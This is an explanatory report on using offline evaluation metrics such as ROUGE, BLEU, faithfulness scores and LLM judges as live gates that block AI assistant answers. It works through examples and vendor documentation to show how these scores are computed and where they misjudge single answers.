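# Using offline evaluation metrics to block AI outputs in production

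## What does it mean to let an evaluation score block an answer?

An evaluation metric for language models is a procedure for scoring an answer, often by comparing it with a second text. Researchers built the early metrics to compare systems. For example, they would run two translation programs on the same few hundred sentences and compare their overall scores. Software companies now also offer these kinds of score for deciding whether a live product shows an answer to the user. A rule that uses a score this way is called a gate, and the score at which its decision changes is called its threshold.

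### One request, step by step

A company might have an assistant that answers questions about its staff handbook. An employee asks how much paid parental leave the company gives and how early they must apply.

The assistant first searches the handbook for the passages that best match the question. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is meant to make the language model answer from documents the company trusts instead of from what it learned in training. Here the search finds the passage that grants sixteen weeks of paid leave but misses the page on notice periods. The software puts the question and the passages into one prompt, and the model writes that the employee gets sixteen weeks and must apply thirty days ahead.

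With a gate, the software holds back the answer the employee would otherwise read now. It passes the answer and the passages to a metric. A common choice is faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that agree with the source text the model received. Some products reduce it to a single verdict, 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. The verdict usually comes from an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to score or classify a model's output. Here the judge finds the sixteen weeks in the passages but not the thirty days, so it returns 0.

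The gate then compares the answer's score with 0, the score the company has configured it to block. The two match, so the employee gets a stock sentence such as "Hallucination detected" instead of the answer. "Hallucination" is the field's word for something a model made up. If the score had been 1, the gate would have sent the answer out unchanged.

Suppose that the handbook does require thirty days' notice, on the page that the search missed. The answer was right, but the employee never saw it. This is a false block, an acceptable answer that the gate stops. The opposite error is a missed failure, an unacceptable answer that the gate lets through. If the search had returned a passage from an outdated edition of the handbook, a wrong answer could have matched that passage and passed. In the false block, the judge followed its prompt, since the retrieved passages didn't mention the thirty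 days. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on whether the company wanted to block wrong answers or answers that the retrieved text doesn't support.

Vendors describe a similar sequence. Hirata's *Enforce Content Policies at the Gateway with AI Gateway Guardrails* covers a feature of MLflow's gateway, which sits between applications and the models they call. The gateway checks each request before the model receives it and checks the response before returning it. If a check blocks either one, the caller receives an error code with the name of the check and the judge's reasons. IBM's *Real-Time Guardrails* adds a third outcome, in which a borderline answer goes to the user but is also logged for human review. Users can notice guardrails even when nothing is blocked. According to DataRobot's *Configure evaluation and moderation*, guardrails evaluate only the complete response, so a chat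 that would otherwise show text as the model produces it shows it all at once.

### Averaging over many answers, deciding about one

Teams use the score differently offline, meaning away from live users. A team keeps a test set, which is a fixed collection of inputs, often with a reference for each one. A reference is a text known to be good, usually written by a person, and the team scores the system's answer against it. *ROUGE* (2004), a package for evaluating automatic summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a machine's summary shares with "ideal" summaries written by people. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) had done something similar for translation. Both measure n-gram overlap, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words.

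Papineni and colleagues developed BLEU because developers changed their translation systems daily, while a human evaluation could take weeks or months. Developers needed a quick score to tell good ideas from bad ones. The team tested BLEU on three commercial programs and two human translators, using about 500 sentences from 40 news stories. BLEU ranked the five in the same order as human judges did.

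A footnote in the same paper limits the result. BLEU needs to match human judgment only "when averaged over a test corpus", and scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgments. In the footnote's example, a system writes "East Asian economy" and loses points, though the phrase is fluent, because every reference happens to have "economy of East Asia". This does little harm when comparing systems, because all of them are scored against the same references, written by several translators with different styles, so these penalties even out.

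A gate acts on a single answer, so errors in the score can't average out. Scores that are about right on average don't help the employee who asked about parental leave. The decision also has to be immediate, because someone is waiting. An engineer comparing two systems offline can inspect strange cases and discount them before acting on the scores, but in production the score takes effect without that review.

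Newer metrics that use a language model to read for meaning have the same problem. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats an LLM judge as a measuring instrument with six parts: the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the scale, the decoding settings (which control how the model picks its words) and the threshold. Validation applies to that combination of parts. Even if a judge ranks whole systems in the order that people would, this does not calibrate its scores for a new threshold. A team that has used a judge to choose between two chatbots therefore knows little about what will happen when the same judge blocks every answer that scores below 0.5.

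Many teams keep a person in the process. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks and don't just answer questions. In that survey, 74% of respondents relied on human checks to evaluate output and 52% relied on LLM judges. All the paper's case-study teams that used a judge also used human review. The judge scored confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. A blocking gate rejects low-scoring responses without expert review.

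### The practice in product documentation

DataRobot sells a platform for building and running machine-learning systems. Its customers define their gates, which the company calls guards, in a configuration file. According to DataRobot's *Moderations guardrails*, each guard has a name, a stage (the user's prompt or the model's response) and an optional intervention, which consists of an action, a condition and a message. The action "block" rejects the text and returns the message to the caller, while "report" records the score and lets the text through. A third action, "replace", substitutes a cleaned version of the text, for example one without personal data, and works only with guards that call a separately deployed model.

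The sample guards that score the quality of a response include these four:

| Guard | What it scores | Action | Condition | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Overlap of single words between the answer and the retrieved passages | Report | None | None |
| Faithfulness | An LLM judge's verdict on whether the passages support the answer | Block | Score equals 0 | "Hallucination detected." |
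| Task adherence | An LLM judge's score for completing the task | Block | Score below 0.5 | "LLM did not complete the requested task." |
| Guideline adherence | An LLM judge's verdict on a rule that the customer writes | Block | Score equals 0 | "Response violates guidelines." |

ROUGE-1 originally compared a summary with summaries that people had written for the purpose. In this file, it compares an answer with the retrieved passages, as DataRobot's *LLM metrics reference* explains, because nobody has written a model answer to a question that an employee has just typed. The sample guard only reports the score. To make it block answers, a customer would change the action and add one condition. DataRobot also has a metric called correctness, which compares an answer with a reference answer on a scale from 1 to 5. It is available only in the platform's playground, where customers run a system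 against an evaluation dataset before deployment. The live system therefore lacks the score that comes closest to measuring what the employee cares about, which is whether the answer is right.

Faithfulness is scored 0 or 1, so a single verdict from the judge decides whether an answer is blocked. Task adherence needs a cut-off that someone must choose. If it is 0.5, for example, the customer must accept that an answer scoring 0.49 is blocked while one scoring 0.51 is sent. The documentation for the guideline guard is inconsistent. The sample sets the action to "block", but a note further down the same page lists guideline adherence among the metrics that are only measured, whatever action the file specifies. A customer who relied on the sample alone would expect blocking that, according to the note, does not happen.

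When the whole pipeline runs, the prompt guards run first, and if one of them blocks, the software never calls the model. Otherwise the model answers and the response guards score its answer. If one of these blocks, the caller gets the message the customer wrote, or an empty string if the customer did not write one. In one of DataRobot's deployment set-ups, the results table also keeps the unmoderated response so a reviewer can read it later, but the employee sees only the message.

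Other products work on the same principle. TruLens' *Guardrails* lets developers set a threshold on a "feedback function", its name for an offline metric, and return a canned reply when an answer fails. The sample reply, "I couldn't find an answer to your question", doesn't tell the user that an answer was generated and withheld. In LiteLLM's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a judge scores a response from 0 to 100 against weighted criteria such as helpfulness and tone. If the score is below the threshold, 80 by default, the calling application receives an error. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* works similarly, with default thresholds of 70 to 75 and separate judges for the user's input, the final answer, the model's requests to use a tool and the data that the tool returns. Grafana's *Set up guards* uses the evaluator types from its monitoring product to allow or deny a request before the model runs,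 so these guards don't evaluate the answer.

This kind of documentation shows that the option exists and that vendors encourage it, but not how many customers turn it on or how many answers they withhold. One setting switches many of these products between monitoring and blocking. LiteLLM's guard, for example, has a "log" mode that records a failing verdict and delivers the response anyway. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for tracking AI experiments, separates guardrails, which change what the user gets, from monitors, which score traffic passively. Both can use the same scorers.

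### Three places for a gate

A response gate, as in the parental-leave example, acts on a single answer. A release gate acts on a change to the software, and a routing gate controls whether a model may receive traffic. All three can use the same metric and even the same threshold, but they rely on a single score to very different degrees.

Langfuse's *LLM regression testing* describes a complete release gate. When a developer proposes changing a prompt, a model or the search component, the gate runs the application over a fixed dataset, has a judge mark each answer as faithful or not, and averages the marks. If the average falls below 0.8, the check fails, and a team can set that failure to block the change from reaching the product. The guide recommends a margin, such as a threshold of 0.8 for a system that normally scores 0.88. It also warns that with fewer than about 20 test items, one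 odd output moves the average by five percentage points or more. A response gate scores only one item, so it has no other marks to average with.

Release gates can also run on live traffic. *Online evals with LLM-as-a-judge* (Yap, 2026) promotes a product from LaunchDarkly, Yap's employer. The product uses an LLM judge to score a sample of responses in the background, then compares the average score for a new prompt with the average for the old one. A significant decline can reverse the change automatically, but one failed answer will not. Yap acknowledges that background scoring cannot stop a bad answer, because the application delivers each answer without waiting for the judge. To stop bad answers, the application must call the judge on every response and wait for the result. For that use, Yap advises teams to choose thresholds from examples that people have reviewed and to keep a way to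 send uncertain cases to human review.

*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents an open-source framework for monitoring compliance with rules such as the EU's AI Act, and it includes a routing gate. Each criterion, such as data privacy, has its own minimum score. A model that falls short on any criterion gets no traffic for that use, however well it does on the rest. The framework also quarantines a model already in production when its score drops below a set level. This work is at an early stage. The experiments ran on a single laptop with four small judge models, which gave the expected answers to between 51.5% and 69.1% of the yes-or-no questions in a set of 49 annotated cases. Judges that are wrong this often could cause a routing gate to exclude a sound model from every request of a given type.

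The rest of this report is mainly about the response gate. This use of the score is the furthest from what its designers intended, and each mistake the gate makes affects a specific person who asked a question.

### Why teams reuse the metric, and what can go wrong

Blocking answers with an evaluation score is attractive because, by the time a product goes live, its developers have usually scored it many times and already have a scorer whose results they know how to interpret. Weights & Biases' *Scorers as guardrails* advertises the chance to "reuse the same evaluation logic that powers offline experiments", and TruLens refers to the "same trusted evaluation metrics". The usual alternative, a classifier trained for the purpose, needs many of the product's own answers labelled good or bad by people, which is slow and costs money, whereas an LLM judge needs a paragraph of instructions. In the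 MLflow gateway that Hirata describes, an operator picks a template and edits the text, and the gate immediately applies to all traffic through that endpoint.

Because of that speed, a gate can be blocking answers before anyone has counted its mistakes. The most basic doubt is whether the score is valid, meaning that it measures what the block is supposed to prevent. In the handbook example, the score measured whether the retrieved passages supported the answer, but the employee needed accurate information about notice periods. Even a valid score produces errors, and their number depends on the threshold and on how common bad answers are. If nearly all answers are good, a gate that seldom errs may still block more good answers than bad ones.

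Error rates also go out of date. A new release of the scoring library can change the judge's prompt or a default setting, and a provider can replace the model behind the judge. The same answer can then get a different score even though the threshold hasn't changed. Developers whose answers keep getting blocked will also adjust the product until the answers pass, which can raise scores without making the answers any better for users.

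## How are the scores computed, and what is missing when they run live?

Suppose an online shoe shop runs an assistant built like the one for the staff handbook. A customer asks about returning a pair of trainers, and the search finds one sentence of the shop's policy: "Customers may return shoes within 30 days for a full refund." The model writes an answer, which a gate must score before the customer sees it.

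### N-gram overlap

ROUGE-1 counts single words. Let m be the number of words that the answer and the comparison text have in common, counting a repeated word only as often as it occurs in both. Three numbers follow from m:

- Precision is m divided by the number of words in the answer. It falls when the answer adds words.
- Recall is m divided by the number of words in the comparison text. It falls when the answer leaves words out.
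- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which works out as 2m divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

Suppose the model answers, "Customers may not return shoes within 30 days for a full refund," which is the opposite of the policy. The answer has 12 words, including all 11 from the policy, so precision is 11/12, recall is 11/11 and F1 is 22/23, or about 0.96.

Now suppose it answers, "You have a month to send them back and get all your money." This is correct, but only one of its 13 words, "a", appears in the policy, so its F1 is 2/24, or about 0.08. A threshold between the two scores would block the correct answer and deliver the wrong one, and a threshold outside that range would block both or deliver both.

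BLEU also counts longer sequences, usually up to four words, and it uses only precision. Papineni and colleagues cap the credit for repeated words, because otherwise a translation consisting of "the" seven times would have perfect precision against "The cat is on the mat". With the cap it gets 2/7. The software computes a capped precision for each sequence length, p1 to p4, and takes their geometric mean. Since very short texts can have high precision, it then multiplies by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length of the answer (c) and of the reference (r):

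BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

The answer with "not" has precisions of 11/12, 9/11, 7/10 and 6/9 and no length penalty, so its BLEU score is about 0.77. The paraphrase shares no pair of neighbouring words with the policy, so p2 and the whole product are zero. A third answer, "Return shoes within 30 days", matches the policy at every sequence length but has only five words, so the penalty cuts its score to e^(−1.2), about 0.30.

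Scoring a single answer makes these effects much worse. Papineni and colleagues knew that the geometric mean becomes zero when any one precision is zero, but they expected this to be extremely rare in a test corpus of reasonable size. They also computed the brevity penalty over the whole corpus, because computing it for each sentence would punish small differences in length on short sentences. In a gate, software can avoid the zeros by smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small positive number, but the smoothing setting also affects the score. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, describes BLEU as "a constellation of parameterized methods", with smoothing and the number of references among the parameters.

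BLEU scores depend considerably on the number of references. In Papineni and colleagues' test, one human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. Both scores are well below 0.5, a threshold that may look modest. No fixed BLEU score marks where acceptable text begins.

### The missing reference

Live questions have no reference text, so the metrics use the retrieved passages instead. DataRobot's ROUGE-1 guard receives these passages only if the customer turns on an option that is off by default. DataRobot says that neither ROUGE-1 nor faithfulness produces meaningful scores when the option is off.

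Using retrieved passages in place of a reference summary changes what ROUGE measures. A person who writes a reference summary selects the content that matters, so a machine summary that shares many of its words has probably selected similar content. Retrieved passages can include irrelevant content, so high overlap with them mainly shows that the model copied. A model can score just as well by copying from an outdated policy as from the current one.

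A difference in length also lowers F1. If the search returns 300 words and the model answers by quoting the right 12-word sentence, precision is 1 but recall is 0.04. F1 is 24/312, about 0.08, as low as the paraphrase scored earlier. A gate on F1 would block this perfect quotation unless the threshold were close to zero. A gate on precision would let it through but would still block paraphrases. Langfuse recommends word overlap only as a first filter, because word overlap does not distinguish a paraphrase from an invention.

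LLM judges are also often used with references offline. G-Eval is the customizable judge in DeepEval, an open-source library of evaluation metrics. According to DeepEval's *G-Eval*, people use it most often for answer correctness, which usually means comparing the answer with an expected one. A live gate has no expected answer, so it has to use a criterion that needs only the question, the passages or the answer itself.

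### Faithfulness: claims, verdicts and a ratio

Faithfulness needs no reference, because it compares the answer with the source text. *Ragas* (2023), the paper behind the best-known version, uses two language model prompts. The first contains the question and the answer, with an instruction to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. The second contains the passages and the statements, with an instruction to decide whether the passages support each statement. The score is F = |V| / |S|, where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number the model judged supported.

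The *Faithfulness* documentation for Ragas, the library that grew out of the paper, includes an example. The source describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. The answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879" contains two statements. Only the first follows from the source, so the answer scores 0.5.

An accurate judge would also give the right scores to the two shoe answers that ROUGE-1 scored wrongly. The answer with "not" would score 0 because the policy contradicts it, and the paraphrase would score 1 because the policy supports everything in it.

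Answers that mix true and false claims are harder. Suppose that the retrieved policy also says refunds go to the original payment card, and the model writes, "You can return the shoes within 30 days and get a full refund. We pay refunds as store credit, and return shipping is free." The judge extracts four claims:

1. The customer can return the shoes within 30 days (supported).
2. The refund is a full one (supported).
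3. The shop pays refunds as store credit (contradicted).
4. Return shipping is free (absent from the passages).

Ragas counts a claim only if it can be inferred from the passages, so the score is 2/4, or 0.50. DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, under its default settings, counts a claim as truthful if it "does not contradict any facts" in the passages. The claim about shipping then counts too, and the score is 3/4, or 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, which DeepEval uses in its sample code, the gate blocks the answer under Ragas's definition but delivers it under DeepEval's. With DeepEval's default threshold of 0.5, the answer passes under both definitions, so the customer receives it and expects store credit.

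DeepEval counts ambiguous claims as faithful by default, though an option changes this. Its documentation describes the metric in two incompatible ways. The calculation section gives the "does not contradict" rule, while the FAQ on the same page says that "a real-world truth absent from the retrieved text still counts as unfaithful". A developer who read only the FAQ would expect the shoe answer to score 0.50.

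The right definition for a gate depends on what the company wants to prevent. DeepEval's default rule would have let through the correct answer about parental leave, even though the search had missed the page on notice periods. The same rule lets through an invented promise of free shipping. In both cases the information is absent from the passages, so the judge can't tell them apart.

### More definitions under the same name

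Cloud APIM's gateway for AI services includes a live faithfulness gate. According to its documentation, *Faithfulness (Hallucination detection)*, the judge marks each statement 1 or 0, and the default threshold is 0.8. By default, a statement that doesn't refer to the source at all gets a 1. In the documentation's example, however, the source gives the Eiffel Tower's location and date, and a statement about its height gets a 0 because the source doesn't mention height. The judge therefore has to decide whether a fact missing from the source is off topic or on topic but unsupported, so a statement about free return shipping could get either score.

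*Ragas Evaluations*, from the monitoring-software vendor Datadog, describes the last step as dividing the number of contradicting statements by the total. Taken literally, this reverses the scale, so a perfect answer scores 0. A team that applied a "block below 0.7" rule to this score would block its best answers.

Other tools give the whole answer a single verdict instead of calculating a ratio. Arize, another monitoring company, scores an answer 1.0 if the source fully supports it and 0.0 if it contains anything absent from the source or contradicting it. *Faithfulness Evaluator*, from the RAG toolkit LlamaIndex, describes a score between 0 and 1, which its sample code treats as pass or fail. Under LlamaIndex's *defaultFaithfulnessTextQaPrompt*, the judge must answer YES or NO, and should answer YES "if any of the context supports the information". This is meant to stop irrelevant passages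 from counting against an answer. But when an answer is half right, the judge still has to give one YES or NO for all four claims.

The same shoe answer would therefore get these scores:

| Tool | What counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas | Claims that follow from the passages | 0.50 |
| DeepEval, default | Claims that don't contradict the passages | 0.75 |
| Cloud APIM, default | Claims that follow from the passages or are unrelated to them | 0.50 or 0.75 |
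| Datadog, as described | Claims that contradict the passages (higher is worse) | 0.25 |
| Arize | The whole answer, which must be fully supported | 0.0 |
| LlamaIndex | The whole answer | YES or NO |

The verdict can also depend on how the software presents the passages to the judge. *Ragas* puts them into one prompt. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), a paper on RAG with video, audio and images, reimplements the metric but checks each statement against one document at a time, because the documents together are too long for the model. Suppose one page says customers can return "category B" items for 30 days and another lists trainers under category B. The two pages together support the claim that trainers have a 30-day return period, but neither page does alone. The Python code in LlamaIndex's *Usage Pattern (Response Evaluation)* loops through the passages, checks the whole answer against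 each one separately, and prints a pass or fail for each. To turn that list into a gate, a developer must decide whether one pass is enough, and an answer that correctly combines two passages might fail on both.

### How the ratio behaves

The score depends on how the judge splits the answer into claims. If it treats "return the shoes within 30 days and get a full refund" as one claim, the shoe answer has three claims instead of four. Under DeepEval's default rule, the score drops from 3/4 to 2/3. That is below 0.7, so the gate blocks an answer it would otherwise have delivered, even though no verdict has changed.

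Short answers can receive only a few scores. An answer with two claims scores 0, 0.5 or 1, so thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 have the same effect on it. In a long answer, each wrong claim lowers the score less, so an answer with ten claims can contain one false statement about money and still score 0.9. If eight of the ten claims are supported, the score is 0.8, and it is unclear whether the answer passes Cloud APIM's default threshold of 0.8, which Cloud APIM describes both as a minimum and as a value that the score must exceed. The ratio also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong refund method lowers the score no more than a wrong shoe colour.

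If an answer makes no factual claims, the formula divides by zero and the programmer has to choose a result. Langfuse's sample code returns 1.0. Langfuse also recommends that the judge ignore hedges and statements such as "I could not find this in the documentation", so that a model doesn't score lower for being honest. Both choices make sense when evaluating faithfulness, but in a gate they let a refusal to answer pass with a perfect score, even when the retrieved text contained the answer. Langfuse uses a separate metric, answer relevance, for that kind of failure.

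### Ratings from an LLM judge

A judge can also rate the whole answer on a scale. The team writes a criterion and often a rubric, which describes what the scores mean. DeepEval's example rubric for correctness uses a scale from 0 to 10. Scores of 0 to 2 mean "factually incorrect", 3 to 6 "mostly correct", 7 to 9 correct with minor details missing, and 10 fully correct. Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, then divides the score by 10. At the default threshold of 0.5, an answer rated 4 fails and one rated 5 passes, although the rubric describes both as mostly correct. The rubric therefore gives the judge no guidance on choosing between a 4 and a 5, which decides whether the user sees the answer. A team that blocks on this score can avoid this by writing the rubric so that one band ends just below the threshold.

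Some judges, such as LiteLLM's, combine several weighted criteria, so high scores on some can make up for a low score on another. If accuracy carries half the weight and helpfulness and tone a quarter each, an answer that scores 60 for accuracy and 100 for the other two has a weighted average of 80 and passes at LiteLLM's default threshold. Dussert's framework avoids this by setting a separate minimum for each criterion.

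The judge's reply is text, and software has to extract the score from it. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a separate component to read the judge's labels before the ratio is computed. DataRobot's sample for a custom safety judge takes the first digit from 1 to 5 in the reply and blocks the answer if that digit is below 2. The prompt instructs the judge to output only the number. If the judge instead writes "On a scale of 1 to 5, I rate this a 5", the software extracts the 1 and blocks an answer that received the top rating. Langfuse recommends a stricter arrangement, in which the judge returns structured data with one entry per claim and ordinary code does the arithmetic.

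*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) starts with a description of the task and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. A language model expands these into evaluation steps. The judge then receives all of this along with the text, and fills in a form with a score. Liu and colleagues found two problems with using that score directly. On some tasks the judge gave nearly everything the same number, such as 3. It also usually returned whole numbers even when the prompt requested decimals, which left many texts tied.

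Their solution uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. They multiply each score by its probability and add up the results:

score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + p(3) × 3 + p(4) × 4 + p(5) × 5

Suppose the judge assigns one answer a probability of 0.1 for a score of 2, 0.5 for 3 and 0.4 for 4, which gives a weighted score of 3.3. Another answer gets probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the same scores, which gives 2.7. Without weighting, the judge would most likely print 3 for both. A gate with a threshold of 3 would pass both on the printed scores but block the second on the weighted ones.

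The weighting only partly captures the judge's uncertainty, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits it with doing so. The weighted score is 3 whether the judge puts all its probability on 3 or splits it evenly between 1 and 5. The difference hardly matters for a ranking of systems, but for a gate the split case is an obvious candidate for human review, and it can't be identified from the average.

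Implementations also differ in how they convert scores to a scale from 0 to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* divides a score from 1 to 5 by 5, so the worst possible answer gets 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to 2.5, below the midpoint of 3. On Confident AI's scale from 0 to 10, the same threshold falls at the midpoint. A team that moves a threshold from one implementation to the other changes how strict its gate is.

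Some providers don't supply token probabilities. GPT-4's were unavailable when Liu and colleagues ran their experiments, so they sampled 20 replies for each text and used the frequency of each score instead. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists probability weighting as optional for this reason. According to an older Confident AI page, DeepEval applies it automatically unless the customer uses a custom judge model. So two products can both report a "G-Eval score" even though one computes a weighted average and the other takes a single whole number from the judge's reply.

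The evaluation steps can vary too. If a developer supplies only a criterion, DeepEval generates new steps on every run, which is the usual cause of inconsistent scores according to its FAQ. In a live gate, the judge could then score identical answers to two customers using different instructions. DeepEval recommends writing the steps once and keeping them fixed. Confident AI reports that a carefully written G-Eval metric varies by only about 0.02 over ten or more runs, but an answer close to the threshold could still pass on one run and fail on the next.

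### What the gate needs, and how long it takes

| Score | What it needs besides the answer | Model calls for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 or BLEU | A reference, or the retrieved passages in its place | None |
| Faithfulness, claim by claim | The question and the retrieved passages | At least two, in sequence |
| Faithfulness, single verdict | The retrieved passages | One |
| Judge rating with fixed steps | Whatever the criterion mentions | One |
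| Judge rating with new steps each time | Whatever the criterion mentions | Two |
| Answer correctness | An expected answer | Not possible on a new question |

The judge must be given the exact passages that the model received. Langfuse points out that if the application discards them after generating the answer, the judge has nothing to check against. This is easy to arrange offline. In DataRobot's faithfulness benchmark, for example, each test case includes a source passage, which goes to the model in the prompt. A live gate depends on the search and on correct configuration. In Cloud APIM's gate, the source text is an optional setting that defaults to a string of two dashes. Statements that don't refer to the source pass by default, and almost no statement refers to two dashes, so a gate left on this setting would probably pass nearly everything.

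Scoring a reply in a conversation can require the earlier turns. If the customer follows up with "And boots?" and the model replies "Yes, the same applies", the reply contains no checkable claim on its own. The *Ragas* prompt includes the question when it extracts statements, which helps, but the judge would also need the previous exchange. LlamaIndex's evaluator considers only the response and the passages. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* uses the conversation history as its source and rates the latest reply on a five-level scale. This supplies the missing context, but a false statement in an earlier reply could then count as support for repeating it. DeepEval has a separate version of G-Eval for whole conversations, which returns one score for all the turns. A gate needs a verdict on the newest reply, and a single score could hide one bad turn in a long, polite conversation.

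Some metrics also make the customer wait. ROUGE-1 runs on the company's own machine without calling a model, but claim-by-claim faithfulness needs at least two calls, and the second can't start until the first has produced the claims. If each takes a second and a half, the customer waits three seconds longer. Having the judge reason before it scores adds more time. *LingoQA* (2023), a paper on question answering for self-driving cars, used GPT-4 to grade answers. The job took more than 13 minutes when GPT-4 gave only a grade and more than 50 when it first devised a grading strategy. Models have become much faster since, and a limit on tokens per minute slowed both runs, but the run with reasoning took roughly four times as long.

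Offline, a slow judge is mostly a budget problem. *Fine-Tuning Qwen 2.5 3B for Realistic Movie Dialogue Generation* (2025) needed 24,000 G-Eval scores and switched from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to the smaller GPT-4o Mini because the first judge was too slow and expensive. Speed and cost also push teams towards small judges for live gates. Cloud APIM recommends a fast, inexpensive model for its gate, while Langfuse, writing mainly about evaluation, recommends a judge stronger than the model that wrote the answer. A team may not be able to follow both recommendations.

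Some vendors replace the judge for live use. Ragas can pass the verdict step to HHEM-2.1-Open, a small, free classifier trained to detect hallucinations, and DeepEval has newer modes that give some or all of the judging to a separate model. Fiddler, which sells monitoring tools, uses its own faithfulness model for real-time guardrails and keeps an LLM judge for monitoring and experiments. This saves time, but the gate then uses a different scorer from the one used during development, so the team can no longer rely on its earlier results to predict how the gate will behave.

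Even a judge that is usually fast will sometimes respond late. By default, DataRobot's software waits ten seconds for each guard and then fails open, letting the answer through without a score even if the judge would have rejected it. Customers can instead set the guard to fail closed, which blocks the answer.

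## Do the scores measure what the block is meant to prevent?

A score that arrives in time is useful only if it is valid. Measurement researchers assess validity for a particular use, so the same score can be valid for ranking systems but invalid for judging one answer. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to LLM judges in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* and argued that teams had adopted the judges faster than anyone had checked them.

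### Averages and single answers

Suppose the shoe shop compares two versions of its assistant. Version A's answers score 0.75 on average and version B's score 0.70. In both versions, single scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, so they typically fall about 0.2 above or below the average. The shop scores 1,000 answers from each. The gap between the averages would vary a little if the shop repeated the test with new questions, and its standard error measures by how much:

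√(0.2²/1,000 + 0.2²/1,000) ≈ 0.009

The gap of 0.05 is more than five times as large, so the shop can be confident that A really does score higher.

When we compare one answer from each version, A's score is 0.05 higher on average, but the standard deviation of the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, A's answer outscores B's only 57% of the time.

The spread of 0.2 could come from real differences in quality between answers, from the metric's mistakes, or from both. The larger the share that comes from mistakes, the less the scores help the team choose which of A's answers to block, and if mistakes account for the whole spread, the scores don't help at all. The averages would be the same in every case, so comparing systems can't show how much the team should rely on a single score when blocking an answer. To find that out, the team needs people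 to judge individual answers, and then has to compare those judgments with the scores.

Mistakes that all go in the same direction don't average out. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had five versions of an assistant, one of them deliberately unhelpful, answer 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored every response, and scores from the much more expensive GPT-5 were treated as the true ones. The cheap judge's averages put 90.9% of the pairs of versions in the right order. But the 95% confidence intervals around those averages, which should contain the true value 95 times in 100, never contained it in 50 repetitions. The cheap judge's scores ranked the versions fairly well but were a poor measure of how good each one was, and a threshold depends on how good an answer is.

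Landesberg and Narayan warn that an uncalibrated judge can reverse a ranking entirely. In their main benchmark the fault was milder, with about one pair in eleven out of order. They also calibrated the judge, using a small sample scored by GPT-5 to learn which GPT-5 score each of the judge's scores corresponds to. This repaired the intervals for the ordinary versions, but the calibrated scores for the unhelpful version were still 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. That error matters for a gate because its purpose is to stop bad answers. Because GPT-5 set the standard, the benchmark measures how well the judge predicts GPT-5's scores rather than people's.

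The same paper reports Youden's J for single decisions. J is the share of positive cases a judge catches minus the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. J averaged about 0.41 when the smaller model GPT-4o mini predicted which of two answers people preferred, and was 0.05 when it judged whether code was correct.

### Word overlap

The evidence against n-gram overlap is strongest for single texts. *References Matter* (2025) takes three sets of documents that several people had each summarized and scores each human summary against the others of the same document, so every summary should do well. On ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order, the averages were between 25 and 29 out of 100. A gate with a threshold of 50 would block the typical human summary.

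The scores also depended heavily on whose summary was the reference. In a set of news articles, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores among the human summaries of one article were about 35 points apart on average. The summarization systems' scores were less than 20 points apart. The two ranges used different references, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the reference can affect the score more than changing the system.

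ROUGE was designed to rank systems, but those rankings can also be unstable. The study drew references at random 100 times and ranked the systems each time. With one reference per document, the BLEU and ROUGE rankings from different draws agreed only weakly or moderately on two of the three sets. They were stable on the third, where summaries were limited to 75 characters. Using more references made the rankings more stable. On the news articles, ROUGE needed five to ten references to match the stability that BERTScore, a metric that compares meanings instead of exact words, achieved with one.

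The scores agreed weakly or not at all with human ratings of individual summaries, and agreement was lower for summaries by current language models than for those by older systems. Three master's students rated model and human summaries of 48 documents and typically gave the models higher marks. When nearly every summary is good, similarity to a particular person's wording is a poor indicator of quality.

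Researchers nevertheless use overlap thresholds to decide whether individual answers are right. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists several papers that do this to test hallucination detectors. Some count an answer as correct when its ROUGE-L score against a reference is above 0.3 and others when it is above 0.5, so an answer that scores 0.4 is correct in one paper and a hallucination in another.

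Overlap scores can still help people decide which answers to check. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) used low overlap to find likely hallucinations for a new dataset called TRIVIA+. They picked questions on which a large model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the known answer, then had people check that answer and two other models' answers to the same questions. About 35% of the answers in the dataset contain a hallucination, so a gate that blocked every answer in it would have stopped more faithful answers than unfaithful ones.

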